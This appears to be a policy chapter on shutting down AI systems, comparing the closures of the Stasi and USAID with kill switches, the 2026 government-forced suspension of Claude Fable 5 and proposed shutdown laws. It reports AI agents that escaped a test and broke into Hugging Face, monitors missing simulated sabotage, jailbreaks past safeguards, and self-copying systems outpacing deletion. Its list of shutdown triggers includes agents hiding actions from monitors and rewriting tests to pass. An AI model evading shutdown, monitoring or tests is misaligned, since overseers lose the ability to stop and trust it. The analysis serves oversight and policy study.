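It took less than six weeks to abolish the Stasi once citizens acted and the government no longer stopped them. East Germans had lived with it for almost forty years, unable to vote it out or take it to court. Its weapons had helped prevent a decision against it but did little to protect it once the ruling party had collapsed.

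### The closing of USAID

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was a civilian agency in a democracy, funded by Congress and with no army. President Kennedy founded it in 1961 to manage American aid abroad. By 2024 it had more than 10,000 staff, most of them overseas, and handled about $40 billion a year.

Opponents of USAID had tried to close it long before 2025. In the 1990s Senator Jesse Helms wanted to fold it and two other agencies into the State Department. A 1998 law abolished the other two but kept USAID as a separate agency. USAID then survived two periods when Republicans held both the presidency and Congress.

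On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department told most aid projects to stop work. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, demanded access to the systems of USAID, the foreign aid agency, which put two security officials on leave after they tried to refuse. On 3 February the agency's headquarters closed to employees, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, announced that he was the agency's acting head. By 10 March, seven weeks after Trump's order, Rubio had cancelled 83 per cent of its programmes.

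Employees, aid organisations and companies went to court, with mixed results.

- On 7 February a judge stopped the government from putting about 2,200 more employees on leave, but he lifted the order two weeks later.
- On 5 March the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, left in place an order to pay nearly two billion dollars for work that contractors and charities had already done.
- On 18 March another judge found that Musk's team had probably violated the constitution, partly because only Congress could abolish an agency that it had created. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later.
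- In August a different appeals court ruled against organisations that were trying to recover the cancelled funding, on the ground that they had no right to bring the claim.

The ruling of 18 March shows how little a court can do when an agency is closed this quickly. By the time the judge found that the closure was probably unlawful, most of the programmes had ended and most of the staff were on leave or dismissed. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025, before Congress had repealed the law that established it. Such a law slows down only a president who waits for Congress to repeal it, so it did not protect USAID from Trump in the way Lewis's figures might suggest.

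Some of the work continued elsewhere. The State Department took over roughly 1,000 programmes, including part of the American effort against HIV. A famine warning system went offline in January and returned in reduced form some months later.

Other work stopped even though the government said it wanted the work to continue. In late January Rubio exempted life-saving aid from the pause, but many organisations could not get their money because the people and payment systems that released it were no longer working. In July the government destroyed about 500 tonnes of emergency biscuits that had expired in a Dubai warehouse.

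The number of deaths caused by the cuts is disputed. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* in July 2025 that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of about 8 million to 20 million. More than 4.5 million of the 14 million would be children under five. They compared death rates in 133 countries over two decades with the USAID money each country had received, and estimated what would happen without most of it. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in deaths the aid caused, and on other donors not filling the gap. Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that nobody had died because of the cuts, which is hard to believe given how many clinics had lost their drugs and staff.

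### Closing an agency and reopening it

Legislators often hesitate before closing an agency because they cannot easily reverse the decision. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which politicians learn whether an agency is any good by watching for failures. Because failures are rare, politicians benefit from waiting for more evidence before doing something irreversible. The risk of termination should then rise at first and fall later. In the data on agencies founded since 1946, the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work.

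They also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit, even though closing an agency ought to save money. A government that still needs the work done has to pay for a replacement, which is harder when money is short.

An agency can lose its staff as quickly as Arthur Andersen, whose clients and employees had left long before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. A later president who wanted to restore USAID might not need a new founding law, if Congress has left the old one in place. But the president would still have to recruit thousands of people experienced in running aid programmes, many of whom will have found other work, and reopen offices in dozens of countries. Charities that had to sue for their money in 2025 may also want part of any new funding in advance.

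## What it takes to switch off an AI system

An AI system can stop within minutes and, unlike a closed agency, start again later exactly as it was. But somebody has to notice that it needs stopping and then reach whoever controls the machines it runs on.

People often call the means of switching off an AI system a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares it with the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. A refinery's owner generally controls both the instruments that detect a leak and the valves that stop it. But one company's AI model may run on a second company's machines, send its traffic over a third company's network and change files that belong to a fourth. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical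 control at a given level the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer.

### Where the switches are

| Level | How to stop a system there | Who holds the switch | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | End its process or cancel its passwords | The deployer | The task it was doing |
| User access | Block an account or an internet address | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | All of that customer's work with the model |
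| Model service | Withdraw the model | The developer | Every customer's work with the model |
| Cloud account | Suspend the account | The cloud company | Any website, database or other program in the account |
| Network | Block an address or disconnect a line | Internet providers and other network operators | Other traffic on the same address or line |
| Data centre | Cut the power or the connection | The operator or its electricity supplier | Everything the other tenants run there |
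| Chip | Disconnect it, or refuse it permission to run | The chip's owner or, under some proposals, a regulator | Whatever else the chip was computing |

Suppose an agent at the benefits office starts sending applicants the wrong letters. The office can stop that agent and lose one morning's work. If the fault lies in the model, every agent that runs it may be making the same mistake, and only the developer can withdraw it from all of them. If a thief has stolen the office's password and is running agents of his own, blocking the account will stop the office's agents as well as his.

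Companies already sell switches for single agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it needs to reach other systems). MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible if the switch is separate from the agent's own software, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends, because the agent then can't turn it off. But an operator can cancel only the credentials she knows about, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had taken others. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* suggests issuing credentials that expire, so that even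 a forgotten agent eventually loses access.

Some researchers want to build the off switch into AI chips, because so few companies make the best ones. According to *The AI regulator's toolbox*, Nvidia designs 80 to 95 per cent of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90 per cent of the most advanced. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. A regulator could then stop a dangerous system by withdrawing the licences of the chips it ran on. Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against people determined to get round it, and that countries would have to agree to build it into every leading chip. *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a HotHardware article on a similar plan, points out that such a switch would attract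 hackers and that a repressive government could use it to close projects it disliked.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also considers milder controls at data centres, such as limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together, so such a limit could obstruct training while leaving the chips usable for smaller jobs.

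Feldgoise and colleagues stress that different incidents need different shutdown methods. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block his account or address without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together, and more bystanders will lose service. Whoever orders the shutdown has to know the source of the problem, which method would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that method and how to reach them. Someone then has to check that the shutdown worked.

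During the break-in at Hugging Face, neither the victim nor OpenAI knew enough to choose the right switch.

A switch is also no use if nobody notices the misconduct. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated acts of sabotage, making ten attempts to detect each one. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of them in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. The test used attacks designed to be difficult, so everyday misconduct may be easier to spot.

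### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case so far of a government stopping a widely used AI model took place in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional software, called classifiers, to detect and block dangerous requests.

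Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. They alerted American officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling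 both models for everyone. It said that the company disagreed with the decision and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Moon (2026) had reported the suspension in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by 12:21 a.m., seven hours after the letter arrived. By the following afternoon, a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

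CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not asked for a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only measure available to it was broader than the law required. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad.

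In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality. Such checks would let most American users keep their access under a similar order. They might also make a government more willing to issue one, since fewer of its own citizens would complain.

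According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the suspension covered Anthropic's website, its interface for other companies' software, and cloud platforms that resell its models, such as Amazon's. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could switch to one of them.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

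The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had changed the safeguards but not the underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

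The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a model worldwide within hours if it runs the model itself. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By comparison, legally abolishing the Stasi and cancelling most of USAID's programmes each took several weeks. An order from Washington also cut off users in every other country, whose governments had no part in the decision.

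How quickly Fable 5 returned may matter as much. It lost none of its abilities while it was off, so a government that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can suspend it before investigating. The pause was still expensive for Anthropic, and critics quoted by NDTV Profit said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

But Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong. It is an American company with known offices and a great deal to lose, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also kept the weights, so it could run the model again if it decided to. Nobody has reported that the model resisted, and the concern was about what users might do with it, not about anything it had done on its own. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it.

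It is also unclear how much danger the suspension removed. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it from another model throughout those 19 days.

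### Copies that nobody can recall

A letter to the developer could not have had the same effect on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot remove the copies already on other people's computers. In November 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights consist of 27 billion numbers, on his laptop. Compressed to half a byte per number, as is common, the weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

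Overseers have more ways to stop a larger model. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. That is more than an AI chip normally holds in its memory, so running the model requires several expensive chips together. Many users therefore rent the machines from a cloud company, which can close their accounts. For a large open-weight model, the power to shut it off moves from the developer to the companies that supply the computing. Stopping the model everywhere would mean persuading all of them, along with every organisation that runs it on its own chips.

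Stolen weights present a similar problem, except that a thief has every reason to hide, whereas users of an open-weight model often say that they use it. The developer may not know about the theft, and if it does, it may not know whom to take to court. A foreign intelligence service could run the model in its own data centre, beyond the reach of any court outside its country. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend better protection for model weights.

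A developer can sometimes stop an agent even when it runs on someone else's computer. Many agents consist of a small program on the user's computer that sends each step of the task to a model on the developer's servers and carries out the response. If the developer cuts off access to the model, the agent can do very little. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the user's computer doesn't need those servers, so only someone who controls the computer, its power or its network can stop it. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal off switch was "near impossible" today. He advises companies to control the agents they run and keep other people's agents out of their systems.

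When a system runs in several countries, no single government can shut down every copy. Suppose it has working copies in five countries, and each government has a 90 per cent chance of shutting down its copy in time. If they act independently, the chance that all five succeed is only 59 per cent, and one surviving copy may be enough to restart the others.

The governments would also have to agree on whose system it was. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Until governments establish this, one may mistake another's runaway system for a deliberate attack.

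### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make any system harder to stop. The table gives an example of each from human institutions, mostly drawn from earlier in this history of closures and failures.

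| Property | Meaning | In an institution | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful faster than people can react | Soldiers who seize a capital overnight | AI that speeds up the development of better AI |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its aims in time | COINTELPRO, secret for 15 years | Aims that tests fail to reveal |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | The Stasi headquarters, which outlasted the district offices | Copies in several data centres |
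| Dependence | Stopping it harms people who rely on it | Clinics that USAID supplied | Hospitals or banks that run on it |
| Defence | It can fight back or deter an attempt to stop it | The Stasi's weapons | Hacking, propaganda or control of weapons |
| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself | A company that enters new markets | Weights that spread to new machines |

Sourbut thinks that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug, so a dangerous system need not have all six. He also separates whether people can stop a system from whether it has a motive to prevent them. A system with no aims at all could be almost impossible to stop if thousands of people kept copies of it.

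Robustness makes a system harder to switch off, but engineers create it on purpose. A hospital wants its software to keep running when a server fails or someone cuts the power, so it uses spare servers, which would also have to be switched off. Sourbut admits that he doesn't know how to prevent this. When he wrote, he thought AI systems were not yet sophisticated enough to build such redundancy for themselves. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did find new ways to communicate after OpenAI had blocked the old ones, which is a modest form of redundancy.

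He gives special attention to expansionism, since a system that copies itself can recover from nearly complete destruction. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and overseers delete 99 per cent of them in one day. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. If the number of copies multiplies by *r* each day, overseers must delete more than 1 − 1/*r* of them daily for the total to fall. With daily doubling, that is more than half of all copies, including any that are hidden. The example assumes that a machine is available to run each new copy, which would be difficult to arrange for a very large model.

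Most of Sourbut's remedies have to be in place before anyone needs to shut a system down. Developers can avoid building systems with these properties, and governments can plan how to cope without a system. He thinks that licensing and monitoring computing power might limit the spread of a self-copying system, but that it would probably be too late to introduce these measures once one had escaped.

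### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what could be done about an AI that has already spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and threatens a catastrophe. No existing system is known to fit that description. Vermeer considered only methods that might work worldwide and that the United States could use quickly by itself, and found three such methods.

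The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics below. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to ruin many small components. But a single explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

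Even then the AI might survive. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the electromagnetic field inside it to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be just as well protected. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack could leave the AI's chips intact while destroying the electricity supply that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that a government could ever be confident that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity.

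Another possibility is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. One way to do this would be to attack the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 main servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory's entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

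A second method would target the system by which networks tell one another where to send data. The United States would need to control almost all the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and most of these companies are probably based abroad. Physically cutting the connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. But disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

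People would suffer badly from any of this, because banks, power stations, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces depend on the internet. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. Somebody would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into as many machines as possible, modify themselves to survive there and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power machine by machine. He thinks such tools would be more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage, but nobody has built one. A hunter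 under tight human control might be too limited to win, and loosening that control would risk creating a second rogue AI.

Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they lack global reach. He acknowledges that they would probably be better where people could identify the machines involved. If governments had agreed beforehand what each would do, many could take such measures at the same time, and none would have to attempt a worldwide shutdown alone.

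## Who may order an AI system to be shut down

The US Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market under a law written to control exports. It could act by letter, without first showing a court that the model was dangerous. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis of most export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge government agencies. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects to President Trump's executive order on AI for similar reasons, describing it as an attempt to bypass the courts through broad executive discretion.

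If nobody has the authority to stop a dangerous system, it may keep running while lawyers argue. But an official who can stop any system could use that power to ruin a company she dislikes. Governments have faced the same problem with companies and banks, and have dealt with it in two ways.

### Dissolving a company and seizing a bank

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers. In Britain, a minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest. In both places a judge decides, and the company can argue its case.

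New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in August 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group whose executives she accused of spending its money on themselves. In March 2022 a judge refused to let her seek dissolution. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the association and its members, that milder remedies were available, and that dissolution could interfere with the members' freedom of speech. The rest of the case continued, and in 2024 a jury ordered the group's former leader to repay more than $4 million. The judge's ruling protected an unpopular organisation from a political opponent, but it came 19 months after she sued.

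A bank can fail in a day, so its regulator can close it before a court reviews the decision. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning, on the grounds that it was insolvent and short of cash, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A nationally chartered bank seized by federal officials has 30 days to ask a judge to remove them.

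Regulators can be trusted with the power to take over a bank partly because legislators have listed the grounds for using it. For example, federal regulators must normally take over a bank within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Examiners have also usually been monitoring the bank for years. Most importantly, a seizure need not interrupt the service. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could use their money again, under new management, on the Monday after it was seized.

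AI has no equivalent of the 2 per cent rule for banks, and new management would not make a dangerous model safe. Moving customers to an older model would be the closest thing to keeping the bank open.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) has sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, brought it before the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It would cover companies that ran such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

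Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

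- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is a system that gains access to its own weights without permission.

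The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Officials would get no direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so the developer would still carry out the shutdown itself. The developer would also have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

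A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not specify how strong the Secretary's evidence must be or when an order expires, and it does not give users their own way to challenge an order in that court.

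Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty would far exceed that. One that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and could lose more by obeying than by paying the penalty. The Secretary could, however, ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against the company.

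The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both of that summer's emergencies, and says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic. Yet the bill's emergency power might not have covered either case. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not caused damage, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped control, but they were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. OpenAI could have argued that this was structured testing, and the government that the test ended when the agents left their closed environment, leaving a court to decide.

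Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports him, because officials could not have known which company to send an order to until a week after the break-in ended. The article also reports a concern that the bill was a hasty reaction to that one incident. This is less convincing, because the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

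In September, *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) described the bill as stalled. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Lieu's party won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the party's incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI in order to protect their own committees' powers.

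### Leaving the decision to the developer

H.R. 9917 both requires a working kill switch and creates a power to order its use. The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, mainly requires the switch. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need one, but the developer would be responsible for using it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

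On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

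California's legislature had passed a similar measure in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

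Thierer also worries that any law requiring a switch might lead companies to meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports H.R. 9917, replies that customers will trust a developer with more important work if it can stop its own agents, just as cars can go fast because they have brakes. If he is right, though, developers already have a commercial reason to build the switch. The stronger argument for requiring one is that customers cannot easily check whether a company's switch works, and an outside auditor could.

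A developer knows its own system better than any official does, and it can act without waiting for the federal government to decide. But it loses money while the system is off. And OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test behind the Hugging Face break-in but let it continue.

### California, Britain and the European Union

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the incidents of 2026. On 18 September he ordered officials to consult experts on changes to California's AI laws, including a kill switch whose reliability an independent organisation would continually check (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). The order did not require anyone to build one.

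The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting report on 18 November. The report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself.

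California's proposal has more safeguards than the federal bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control, before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

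Much of the evidence would come from licensed auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that choose them. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning the auditors instead. State legislators return on 7 December and can then introduce bills based on the recommendations. Until they pass one, California has to rely on its ordinary powers. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the week the report came out.

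Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that a British member of parliament proposed adding a kill switch to forthcoming legislation. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected such calls. The remark in Hale's title ends "created in the US", which suggests that a purely British switch would not protect Britain from American systems. Britain has export controls that could cover AI, but they are mainly meant to keep dangerous technology from leaving the country.

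The European Commission already has a broader power under the AI Act, which allows it to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request, and the provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about widespread harm. The test for withdrawal is looser, since it need only be "necessary and appropriate". The power applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

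| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, indirectly | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Before Congress, which has not passed it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Mainly the developer | Before Congress, which has not passed it |
| California's SB 1047 | Mainly the developer | Dead since Newsom's veto in 2024 |
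| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials, if the developer does not act | Awaiting a bill |
| British export controls | Ministers, indirectly | In force, but the government has rejected a kill switch |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | In force |

### Whether officials would abuse the power

Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), in the American law and national security publication Lawfare, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 does at least name the person who would decide, but some critics object to that choice. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would make the decision.

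The administration's record gives grounds for concern. In August a judge found that one of the administration's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, although an appeals court upheld the other. A shutdown order would give the administration more power over a company than either designation, since it could stop the company's sales to everyone.

The bill's definition of lost control would make a shutdown order easy to justify. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program will pass is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which counts as lost control under the bill even if it causes no death or damage. A Secretary who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could not cite those answers as a reason to shut it down, but she could cite an incident like this one and overlook the same conduct at a friendlier company.

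Her order would still have to be proportionate, and the D.C. Circuit could overturn it. By then the company might have lost its customers, as Arthur Andersen did. California's version would let a judge intervene sooner and would require stronger evidence, so it would be harder to abuse.

Lieu says the government needs a clear authority and process for shutting down rogue models. This is reasonable, because the government has already shut down a model without them. But H.R. 9917 would leave the export laws in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another letter from the Commerce Department instead.

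### Deciding before the facts are clear

Even an honest official may have only hours to decide whether to suspend a model. Suppose a week's suspension would cost the model's users and developer $200 million and would prevent a possible attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The suspension is worth its cost if the chance that the threat is real is above 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million. If the suspension had to last 25 weeks to prevent the attack, it would cost $5 billion, and the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

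Weak evidence can justify a short suspension but not a long one. Similarly, an emergency order that an American federal court issues without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to an extension. An AI shutdown order could work the same way, with officials needing better evidence at each renewal. H.R. 9917 has no such limit. California, by contrast, requires compelling evidence, which officials may not have in the first hours, when a short pause would be most useful.

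The arithmetic also assumes that stopping the model does no damage beyond its price. If the model helps to run a power grid or a hospital, stopping it abruptly could put lives at risk. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. This might happen if a hostile state broke into the switch and turned off a model that half the country's hospitals relied on.

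The sponsors' main reply is that most orders need not be shutdowns. Under their bill, officials can begin by limiting access, and should consider backup systems and the effect on critical infrastructure. A backup helps only if it exists before the emergency and does not have the same fault. An older model might also be inadequate for a hospital that had designed its work around the newest one.

### Models outside the law's reach

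These powers work best on a large company that runs its own model in the country that gives the order. H.R. 9917 would probably miss a developer that only published its weights, because it would offer no hosted service and may earn little from the model. The Secretary could widen the definitions, and the bill asks her to consider how developers make weights available, but wider definitions would not recall copies already downloaded. California's report concedes that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

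A shutdown law might even encourage some users to move to open-weight models, since a business that fears an order from Washington can avoid it by running one on its own machines. Foreign governments that want protection from another government's shutdown orders also have a reason to acquire models that nobody else can turn off. Mondaq's article notes that the suspension of Anthropic's models cut Britain off without warning, and treats dependence on American AI as a national security risk.

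## What resists a shutdown: the system, its users and its owner

A government with the legal power to stop an AI system may still meet resistance. The system's users and owner may resist much as an agency's clients and staff resist its closure, and the system itself might resist too. Researchers have mostly studied resistance by the system, although the clearest case of successful resistance so far came from users.

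### Why a system might avoid a shutdown

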